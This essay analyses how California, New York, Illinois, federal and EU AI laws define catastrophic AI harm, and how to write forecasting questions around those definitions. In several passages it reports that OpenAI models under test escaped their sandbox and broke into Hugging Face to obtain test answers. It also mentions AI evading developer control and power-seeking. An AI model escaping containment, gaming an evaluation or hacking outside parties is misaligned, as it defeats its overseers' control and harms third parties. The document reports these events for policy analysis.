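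Another market referred to the bill without quoting its definitions, and the bill changed while people were trading. Manifold's *Assuming SB 1047 is passed, will the "compute threshold" of 10^26 flop* asked whether lawmakers would raise the threshold before 2030. The market's creator had promised to follow whatever threshold became law. Legislators then added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, and a trader asked how this affected the question. One answer was that raising either number would count. In another comment, someone asked the site's moderators to declare the question ambiguous.

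At least one market concerned whether an AI would cause $500 million in damage by the end of 2026 if SB 1047 became law. Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025* lists it as a related question, without a probability. The related question's title uses the bill's damage figure but none of the conditions that defined a critical harm. SB 1047 was vetoed, so the question's premise was not met.

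Most other markets about these laws concern what happens to the law itself. Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session* would also have counted a "substantively similar bill", and it resolved No on the day of the veto. A little-traded Manifold question is about whether Congress will override SB 53.

Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026* shows that a market's resolution can depend on whether an amended bill counts as the same bill. Its author intended to ignore amendments, even ones that greatly weakened the bill, unless they made it a fundamentally different bill. On 11 December 2025 the author added that if the text of California's SB 53 replaced the bill almost word for word, the market would resolve to "Not approved by the legislature". Governor Hochul signed the original text eight days later, after agreeing to amendments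 that would bring in California's definitions the following March. The original was therefore law on the market's deadline. If the legislature had made those amendments before she signed, the author's rule would have pointed to the opposite answer.

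## Whether a catastrophe could fall outside every legal definition

Some catastrophes might not meet any of the legal definitions a forecasting question uses. This could happen even if the question writer names several laws to fill the gaps in one statute and counts any disaster that meets at least one of their definitions.

Even if every legal definition excludes some catastrophe, it doesn't follow that a single catastrophe falls outside all of them. A catastrophe that one definition excludes may be covered by another, just as a building can be guarded every night even though each guard has some nights off.

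### The argument

1. Each text restricts which models count, what the AI must have done and how it must have contributed to the harm. Some texts also restrict the developer or the place.
2. At least one plausible catastrophe breaks a restriction in every text.
3. A resolver who applies a text as written has to answer No if the event breaks any of its restrictions.
4. A question that uses one of the texts could therefore resolve No after a catastrophe, and so could a question that counts an event under any of them.

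The first premise can be checked by reading the legal texts, and some of their restrictions are very specific. The amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, exempts by name the Empire AI consortium, a research computing project in New York. SB 53's definitions have no geographic restriction, but the argument doesn't need one, because a catastrophe that fails to meet any single restriction falls outside the definition.

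The second premise needs an example.

### Six disasters under four texts

The table below includes five disasters that fit at least one definition poorly and one that should meet all four. In that last case, an American company spends $300 million training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and runs it on servers in New York. The model escapes the company's control, breaks into Californian hospitals' systems and demands a ransom. When the hospitals don't pay, it shuts the systems down and 300 patients die. The company's safety report had warned of this danger.

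| Disaster | SB 1047 | Original RAISE text | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped model extorts hospitals | Yes: cyberattack on critical infrastructure | Yes: crime without human intervention | Yes: unsupervised cyberattack | Yes: same item, and the model ran in New York |
| Attackers make a pathogen with a model below 10^26 operations | No: not a covered model | No: not a frontier model, unless distilled from one | No: not a frontier model | No: not a frontier model |
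| Attackers make a chemical weapon with an altered foreign open-weight model | **Doubtful**: list of derivatives | **Doubtful**: test for intervening humans; New York scope | Probably yes: expert-level help, anywhere | **Doubtful**: New York scope |
| A model assembles public papers into a guide to a biological weapon | Probably yes: not accessible to an ordinary person | **Doubtful**: test for intervening humans | Probably yes: nothing public in a similar form | Probably yes: same clause |
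| People direct a cyberattack on hospitals | Yes for California's critical infrastructure; otherwise **doubtful**: "other grave harms" | Probably not: people intervened | No: people supervised it | No: people supervised it |
| Ordinary operating error poisons a water supply | **Doubtful**: "other grave harms" | No: not a crime | Probably not: no listed conduct | Probably not: no listed conduct |

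Only the model below the threshold gets No from all four texts, but one such case is enough for the second premise.

The two possible exceptions, SB 53's whistleblower chapter and the original RAISE text's clause on distilled models, don't apply if the developer is a start-up that has never trained a larger model. Under the whistleblower chapter, a catastrophic risk must involve a frontier developer, and the start-up isn't one. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, its training run of 8 × 10^25 operations cost $80 million, which is too little to make it a "large developer" under the original RAISE text.

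SB 1047 would have let a state agency lower the computing threshold but not change the cost test, so a model that cost $80 million to train would have stayed outside the bill.

Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's 2026 models make it more plausible that a model this small could help to cause a catastrophe, though they don't prove that any model below the threshold could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Training methods keep improving, so it would be rash to assume that no model below the threshold will be able to do this by 2030.

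### The open-ended item in SB 1047

SB 1047's item on "other grave harms" of comparable severity seems the best candidate for a definition without gaps. It is the reason for two of the doubtful verdicts in the table. A resolver might think 2,000 deaths from a pathogen are obviously comparable to the other harms on the list.

But this item only removes the need for a particular kind of conduct. Like every harm on the list, it must still be "caused or materially enabled by a covered model or covered model derivative", so a large enough model has to be involved. The bill's exclusions, including the one for public information, also apply to the whole list.

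It's also unclear whether the item includes accidents. Courts often read general words at the end of a list as limited to things of the same kind as the specific items before them. The specific items in SB 1047 all involve a weapon, a cyberattack or a crime, and an ordinary mistake at a water plant involves none of these. The item also refers to harms to "public safety and security", and the mistake arguably harmed only safety. But the drafters made severity the basis of comparison, and 120 deaths are equally severe whether or not anyone committed a crime. Both readings are reasonable, and no court will choose between them because Newsom vetoed the bill.

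### Wider definitions in bills from 2026

Illinois legislators considered a wider definition of "critical harm" in 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) uses the same casualty threshold as the original RAISE text and a similar list of weapons and crimes committed without human supervision. But it has no exclusion for public information and no special test for harm by an intervening human. It covers any model whose training used more than 10^26 operations *or* cost more than $100 million, whoever developed it. It also includes crimes of negligence.

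The bill could define critical harms broadly because it would have protected companies. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and followed the protocol, would not have been liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A broader definition would therefore have protected companies from more lawsuits. Under the other laws, a company would normally prefer a narrow definition.

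SB 3444 went back to the Illinois Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, according to the General Assembly's *SB3444* page. Six weeks later, as Dougherty reported, Governor JB Pritzker instead signed SB 315, the bill modelled on the California and New York laws.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) largely follows SB 53 but adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the item on weapons. That item has no test for human oversight, so it could cover a cyberattack that people direct. The bill's definitions don't explain what a cyber weapon is.

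The FRONTIER Act also replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available", and keeps SB 53's exclusion for public information. Suppose a model spends months explaining public papers to an attacker. The item on weapons could cover this because the tutoring wasn't publicly available, while the exclusion could rule it out because the facts were.

| Disaster | Illinois SB 3444 | FRONTIER Act |
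|---|---|---|
| Model below 10^26 operations | No: training cost only $80 million | No: not a frontier model |
| Altered foreign open-weight model | Probably yes: no limit on place | Probably yes: use in "foreign commerce" is enough |
| Assembled public papers | Probably yes: no exclusion | **Doubtful**: two tests of public availability |
| Cyberattack that people direct | Probably not: people intervened | Probably yes: "cyber weapon" |
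| Ordinary operating error | **Doubtful**: may not amount to criminal negligence | Probably not: no listed conduct |

Both bills fill gaps in the enacted laws, but neither covers models below the computing threshold. The FRONTIER Act could widen that gap, because it would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which normally make smaller models more dangerous and so are a reason to lower the threshold.

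A third federal proposal, the draft Great American AI Act from June 2026, doesn't require a single incident in its definition of catastrophic risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Deaths spread over many hospitals and months could therefore count together. But the draft treats a company as a frontier developer only if it has more than $50 million in revenue, whereas the state laws set no minimum for that category. If the draft's definition of catastrophic risk depends on a frontier developer's activities, as the state definitions do, it would leave out a disaster from a start-up with no revenue, however large its model.

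In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override state AI laws.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. A question writer can still quote a pending bill, since its wording works as well for resolution criteria even if Congress never enacts it.

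The Future of Life Institute's model bill is the clearest exception among the proposals. Its definition of catastrophic harm applies to any AI model, so it could cover harm from the start-up's model, even though the start-up probably wouldn't be liable.

### European law and ordinary criminal law

The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" has no computing threshold. It applies to an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or certain other serious harms. The water plant disaster fits easily. The attacks probably fit too, although a lawyer could argue that there was no incident or malfunction because the AI system did what its user asked.

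The European definition is a counterexample to the claim that a catastrophe could escape *every* legal definition. But a question writer couldn't use it alone to identify catastrophes, because a single death is enough to meet it. The EU AI Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

Criminal laws that don't mention AI are also counterexamples. US federal law makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, no matter what software the attacker used. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, allows a life sentence for someone who knowingly or recklessly causes a death by intentionally damaging a computer. It could apply to the people who directed the attack on hospitals, if an American court had jurisdiction over them.

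Terrorism laws are narrower because they depend on motive. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 generally requires an attempt to influence a government or intimidate the public for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. If a gang attacked hospitals only for money, the attack probably wouldn't count as terrorism.

These laws cover the attacks but not the operating error, because nobody at the water plant meant to hurt anyone. Families could still sue for wrongful death, and in that broad sense almost any disaster caused by carelessness falls under some law. But all of these laws apply whether or not AI caused the harm. A question that used only the federal law on biological weapons could resolve Yes after an attack by trained scientists who had never used an AI model.

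A military disaster could fall outside nearly all of these laws. Suppose a foreign army trains its own model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and officers direct it in a wartime attack on another country's power grid that kills thousands of people. The model is too small for the American definitions, the European act exempts military systems, and ordinary hacking laws apply poorly to acts of war.

### How far "every" holds

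The answer depends on which definitions count. The table below assumes that a start-up made the model below the threshold.

| Definitions that count | Which of the five difficult disasters would probably fail all of them |
|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws in effect from January 2027 | Model below the threshold; cyberattack that people direct; operating error |
| Those laws, SB 1047 and the original RAISE text | Model below the threshold |
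| All of the above, SB 3444 and the FRONTIER Act | Model below the threshold |
| All of the above and the Future of Life Institute model bill | None |

The claim therefore holds for every definition of an AI catastrophe that California, New York or Illinois has passed, but not for every proposed one. It is plainly false for law in general.

Lowering the computing threshold to 10^25 operations would bring the start-up's model under the definitions, but a model trained with 9 × 10^24 could still fall outside them.

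The three state laws in the table's first row leave out the same three of the five disasters because their definitions are so similar. The Illinois General Assembly repeated California's definitions almost word for word in SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized". This helps companies that operate in all three states, but three nearly identical definitions are hardly more useful for a forecasting question than one.

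The definitions may become even more alike. Under AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the state's yearly recommendations on which models and developers to cover must align with any federal definition, as far as the law's purposes allow.

### From gaps to a forecast

The numbers from here on are illustrative. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe before some date, and a forecasting question uses SB 53's definition. The table shows how many of 1,000 possible catastrophes remain after each of the definition's tests. Each pass rate applies only to the catastrophes that passed the earlier tests, so one that would fail several tests is removed only once.

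| Test | Pass rate | Catastrophes remaining |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model and, where necessary, a frontier developer | 60% | 600 |
| Conduct on the law's list | 70% | 420 |
| No exclusion applies | 85% | 357 |
| The risk was foreseeable and the contribution material | 80% | 286 |

The coverage rate is

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.29

and, if there are no false Yes resolutions, the correct forecast is

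0.10 × 0.29 ≈ 2.9%

None of the tests is very strict by itself, but together they exclude 71% of the catastrophes.

Relaxing the test for models and developers, which has the lowest pass rate, would raise the forecast most. If 90% of catastrophes passed that test, the forecast would rise to 4.3%, while removing the exclusions entirely would raise it only to 3.4%. These figures assume that the other pass rates stay the same, which may be wrong, because disasters involving smaller models might fail the later tests more often.

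Adding the New York and Illinois laws would barely change the result. Three identical definitions would cover the same 29% of catastrophes as one, whereas three that each covered 29% independently would together cover about 64% (1 − 0.71³).

A reader could recover the original 10% by dividing the forecast by the coverage rate, but nobody knows that rate. If it is between 20% and 50%, a forecast of 2.9% implies a chance of catastrophe of about 6% to 14%.

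The third premise of the argument also affects the forecast, because resolvers don't always apply a text as written. After an obvious catastrophe, a resolver might decide that the question's author would have wanted a Yes. Suppose there is a 30% chance of this whenever a catastrophe fails the definition. The chance that a catastrophe leads to a Yes is then

0.29 + 0.3 × 0.71 ≈ 50%

and the correct forecast is about 5%. A lenient resolver makes the question more accurate on average, but forecasters then have to predict the resolver's temperament as well as the future of AI.

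### When danger rises and the forecast falls

More efficient training can raise the danger while lowering the coverage rate. If the chance of a catastrophe rises from 4% to 6% but the coverage rate falls from 70% to 40%, the correct forecast falls from 2.8% to 2.4%. With a 6% chance of catastrophe, any coverage rate below about 47% (2.8 divided by 6) puts the forecast below the original 2.8%.

The forecast could also rise without any change in the danger. If a question was tied to whichever legal definition was current, and Congress enacted one that included cyber weapons, the forecast would probably go up the same day.

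### False Yes resolutions

A question about critical safety incidents under the FRONTIER Act could easily resolve Yes without a catastrophe, because the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt.

Return to the 10% chance of a catastrophe and the 29% coverage rate, and suppose there is an 8% chance of a false Yes if no catastrophe happens. Out of 1,000 possible futures, the results would be:

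| | Question resolves Yes | Question resolves No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 29 | 71 | 100 |
| No catastrophe | 72 | 828 | 900 |
| Total | 101 | 899 | 1,000 |

The correct forecast is 10.1%, almost exactly the chance of a catastrophe, but the question's resolution is a poor indicator of whether one occurred. Only 29 of the 101 Yes resolutions follow a catastrophe, and after a No there is still about an 8% chance that one has occurred.

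To test a definition, a question writer therefore has to check whether the question resolves Yes or No in the right cases, as well as whether the average forecast looks sensible.

### What the scores reward

With no false Yes resolutions, someone who submits 10% because they think there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe will on average get a worse Brier score than someone who submits 2.9%. The expected penalty is the square of the gap between the two forecasts:

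(0.10 − 0.029)² ≈ 0.005

The best achievable expected score on this question is about 0.028, so the penalty makes the first forecaster's expected score about 18% worse.

If a catastrophe happens but doesn't meet the definition, the question resolves No. The forecaster who submitted 10% then scores 0.01, and the one who submitted 2.9% scores about 0.0008. Someone who thought a catastrophe was almost impossible and submitted 0.1% scores 0.000001, the best of the three. If a site gives more weight to people with good scores, it will give the most weight to the person who most underestimated the danger.

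Scores can also hide large disagreements. Suppose one forecaster sees a 10% chance of a catastrophe and thinks the definition covers 29% of catastrophes. Another sees a 3% chance and thinks the definition covers nearly 97%. Both submit 2.9%. They will receive the same score however the question resolves, although the first thinks a catastrophe is more than three times as likely as the second does.

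## Adapting a statutory definition for a forecasting question

A question writer should first decide whether the question is about the law or about disasters. If it is about the law, the writer should use the statutory definition unchanged.

### Questions about the law itself

For example, someone might ask whether California's first yearly report will count at least one critical safety incident. Companies and the state's Office of Emergency Services both apply the statutory definition, so rewording it in the question to cover more catastrophes would only make the forecast less accurate.

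The question writer still has to specify whose reading of the definition counts. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to the test. Nobody was hurt, so only the item on deceiving the developer was likely to apply. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that California's law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, thought the exclusion arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But they doubted that the hack demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

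An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The official's view matters more than any outside lawyer's for a question about the office's count.

The individual reports are confidential, and even legislators may receive redacted copies (CalMatters, 2025). The first anonymized summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

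These summaries could mislead a forecaster. They include only incidents that the office has reviewed, so one reported in late December may not appear for another year. The office must also leave out information that would compromise trade secrets or public safety. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, the office may let companies follow an equally strict federal reporting rule instead, even if that rule doesn't require reports to California. The state's count could then fall even as incidents rose. A question about the summary should also specify how it resolves if the summary is late or gives no number.

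### What to keep, drop and replace

For a question about disasters, SB 53's text is a reasonable starting point, but most of its elements need changes.

| Element of SB 53 | Change | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Keep | Officials already use these figures | Many people would call 51 injuries an accident, not a catastrophe |
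| Weapons, attacks and evading control | Keep; add conventional weapons and operating errors | People who ask about AI disasters usually want to count these too | More arguments about ordinary accidents |
| No meaningful human oversight | Drop | An attack that people direct can depend on AI | The resolver has to judge how much the AI helped |
| Single incident | Keep, but define it | One fault can kill people in many places | A fixed period still excludes slow harm |
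| Developer, revenue and computing power | Drop | Small models can be dangerous, and outsiders often can't check their size | Narrow systems, such as medical scanners, can count |
| Any link to a state | Drop, and say so | Deaths abroad count equally | Evidence may be poor where the press isn't free |
| Foreseeable and material risk | Drop | Surprising disasters count too | Freak accidents can count |
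| Lawful federal activity | Replace with a rule about war | The nationality of the government shouldn't matter | Wars fought with AI mostly don't count |
| Material contribution | Replace with a comparison to a world without AI | The resolver knows what to compare | That world may be hard to imagine |
| Public information | Replace with whether these people could have used it without AI | A paper that nobody involved could understand is little help | The resolver has to judge the attackers' abilities |

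Without a computing threshold, the question needs another way to define AI. SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, but this definition might cover quite simple software. The sample question below requires that the software learned its behavior from data. Someone interested only in general-purpose AI could require a foundation model instead, but the question would then not count a disaster involving a program that only designs proteins.

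Adding operating errors to the definition also removes the need to judge a model's state of mind. The deaths in the underground factory can count whether switching off the fans looks more like murder or a mistake.

The causal test is the hardest part to write. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) asked forecasters whether the human population would fall below 5,000 by 2100 with AI as a "proximate cause". Lawyers use that phrase for a test that often includes foreseeability, but other readers may take it to mean the main cause. A longer test can specify exactly what the resolver should compare.

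### A sample question

> **Will an AI system cause a disaster between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030?**
>
> The question resolves Yes if all four conditions hold:
>
> 1. *Harm.* During this period, an incident anywhere in the world kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. A serious injury is one that requires at least one night in hospital. Falls in share prices don't count. Harms within a 12-month period count as one incident if they come from the same attack, plan or fault.
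> 2. *AI system.* The incident involves software that learned its behavior from data. The software's size, developer and location don't matter.
> 3. *Conduct.* The AI system helped people make a weapon or carry out an attack, carried out an attack itself, evaded the control of its developer or user, or made an error while running equipment or a service. The amount of human supervision doesn't matter.
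> 4. *Cause.* More likely than not, more than 50 of the deaths and serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of the damage, would not have happened within the following year without AI. For an attack by people, the comparison is with the same people having the same money, skills, helpers and internet access, but no AI system. For an error, the comparison is with a competent person or ordinary software doing the job.
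>
> Harm that a government's forces intended to inflict in a war doesn't count.
>
> *Evidence.* The resolver may rely on findings by courts, governments and official inquiries in any country; technical reports by developers, victims or independent investigators; and articles in major news outlets that cite documents or named witnesses. An official finding isn't necessary.
>
> *Late findings.* Evidence counts only if it becomes public by 31 December 2031. If an incident might still qualify, the question stays unresolved until then.
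>
> *Doubtful cases.* Before the question opens, the site names three people with no stake in the answer. In a doubtful case, each publishes a probability that all the conditions hold, with reasons. The question resolves Yes if the middle probability is above 50%, and otherwise No.

The extra year allows for late findings, because first accounts are often incomplete. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in five days before OpenAI identified its own models as the source. By the end of the month, OpenAI had found that the incident affected more outside organizations than it had first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). But the extra year means forecasters may have to wait until 2032 for their scores.

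A resolver could also find news reports of the break-in collected in the AI Incident Database. An entry there would not be enough by itself, because the resolver would still have to check what cause the reports give.

### The earlier cases under the new wording

| Case | SB 53 | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| A model below the computing threshold helps a group release a pathogen, and 2,000 people die | No | Yes, if the group couldn't have done it without AI |
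| A model explains an old thesis to an attacker, who uses it to make a weapon | Probably not | Yes, if the attacker couldn't have found and understood it alone and the harm is large enough |
| Four people direct a cyberattack that kills 400 patients | No | Yes, if they would have killed fewer than 350 without AI |
| A model misreads a new sensor at a water plant, and 120 people die | Probably not | Yes, if a competent operator would have noticed the change in units |
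| A model's conduct contributes to 150 deaths across 300 hospitals in ten months | Doubtful | Yes, if one fault explains enough of the deaths |
| A foreign army uses AI to attack a power grid in wartime | No | No, if the army intended the harm |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | No, according to the state | No: nobody was hurt, and the known losses were small |

The causal test also applies to a fleet of self-driving cars that is safer than human drivers. The question resolves No even if a single software fault causes the fleet to kill 60 people, as long as competent drivers would have killed just as many.

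The sample question still has gaps. Like the statutory text, it will probably resolve No if nobody finds the machines on which attackers ran an open-weight model. It also excludes a deadly riot caused by a chatbot's false rumor, unless someone used the rumor as an attack. And if AI shortens work on a weapon from ten months to six, an attack with that weapon doesn't count, because it would have happened within the following year without AI.

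The comparison will also get harder as AI spreads. By 2030 a hospital may have reorganized its work around AI so thoroughly that nobody can say how many patients would have died without it.

### A pair of questions

A forecaster who wants to know about both disasters and the law can ask two questions:

1. The event question is the sample question above.
2. The coverage question asks whether, if the event question resolves Yes, the first qualifying incident also meets SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. If the event question resolves No, the site annuls this one.

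The forecast for the coverage question is an estimate of the coverage rate. For example, if forecasters give the event question 8% and the coverage question 35%, the chance of a disaster whose first case meets SB 53's definition is

0.08 × 0.35 = 2.8%

A single question using SB 53's text might have produced the same 2.8% without showing the two forecasts behind it. With both forecasts, readers can see whether more efficient training raises the event forecast and lowers the coverage forecast.

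The main weakness of the coverage question is that it counts only if there is a disaster. In this example, there is a 92% chance that nobody ever receives a score for it, so forecasters have little reason to work hard on their answers. A site could avoid this by asking for the probability that a disaster happens *and* the first one meets SB 53's definition. It could then divide:

2.8% / 8% = 35%

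This version always produces a score, but dividing one forecast by the other magnifies small errors. If each forecast were off by one percentage point, in opposite directions, the estimated coverage rate would be either 20% (1.8 / 9) or 54% (3.8 / 7). A survey that pays experts for their time should probably ask the coverage question directly, while a prediction market may do better with the combined question.

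The estimate applies only to disasters that the event question counts. The pair does not show whether SB 53 would cover the disasters that the sample question misses.

Some forecasters have experience with questions of this kind. McCaslin and colleagues asked eight superforecasters how a Yes or No resolution to each of 75 other questions would change their estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI. The researchers warned that the tasks were unusually difficult and that the forecasters had to answer quickly.

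### Fixing the version

The coverage question needs to refer to one fixed version of the bill. An analysis for the California State Assembly in mid-2025 described SB 53's catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In a later analysis, the death threshold was 50. A question written that summer that cited only "SB 53" could have referred to either threshold.

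The text may soon change again. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on AI safety legislation after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). OpenAI has asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. It also wants developers to monitor for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). If the definition of a critical safety incident included such conduct, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face could qualify even if no one was injured.

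The question writer should name the section, quote its text and give a date, for example "section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code, as it stood on 5 December 2026". However, by 2030 the quoted text may differ from the law that officials use. The site could open a new coverage question after each amendment and keep the old one running.

A question about the law itself, such as how many incidents California will count in 2029, should usually follow whatever definition is in force that year instead, because the office will use that one.

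### Panels and mechanical criteria

Mechanical criteria leave the resolver little to judge. For example, a question on Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site, was about whether a California ballot measure on AI chatbots would collect enough signatures. It relied on announcements by the California Secretary of State. If the state moved the deadline, the question would stay open until the new date if that was still in 2026, and otherwise close No.

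Adapting a statutory definition works well when an official has to publish whether it was met, but no official has to announce whether AI caused a disaster. KQED found no rule in force that requires public disclosure of escapes like OpenAI's.

McCaslin and colleagues made criteria more mechanical in another way, by setting a cost threshold. One of their questions resolves Yes if AI developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI that has shown power-seeking behavior, at a cost of more than $5 million. Resolvers can measure the spending, but they still have to decide whether the AI was seeking power. A case would not count if the company failed to notice the behavior or shut the system down cheaply.

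A panel can consider evidence that no rule covers, including what attackers could have done without AI. But forecasters then have to predict the panel's judgment, and after an attack that leaves no records, the panel may know no more than the forecasters do. If each of three panelists is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The panelists will probably read the same reports, though, and so often make the same mistakes, which would make the majority less reliable than that.

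The sample question uses a panel only for doubtful cases. Death tolls, damage and dates seldom need one, but causation often will.

Writing careful questions also takes a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people to produce their 75 questions. They found that, among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative about extinction risk as popular questions on two forecasting platforms, though this result comes from only eight forecasters. The most informative question in their comparison was about AI causing large-scale deaths with an ineffectual response, which suggests that questions about concrete disasters can be worth the effort.

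### Missed events and disputed ones

A critic could object that the broader wording covers disasters the statute misses but causes more disputes about which ones count. Anyone who knows how much computing was used to train a model can tell whether it meets SB 53's threshold, whereas honest people can disagree about what attackers would have managed without AI. Forecasters may stop taking part if they think a panel's opinions decide their scores.

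The statutory text also causes disputes, as the different readings of the Hugging Face break-in show. But the sample question requires harder judgments about causation, and some of them will be wrong.

Whether the broader sample question is worth using depends partly on how rare disasters are. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of a disaster, SB 53's text missed 71 of the 100 disasters in 1,000 possible futures. If the sample question missed only 15, it would miss 56 fewer. It would then make fewer errors overall as long as it added fewer than 56 false Yes resolutions in the 900 futures without a disaster, or about 6% of them.

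If the chance of a disaster is 1%, the same calculation allows a rate of only 0.6%. With the 3% chance assumed earlier of a mass-casualty attack in which AI makes no real difference, a panel that wrongly blamed AI for a fifth of such attacks would reach that limit.
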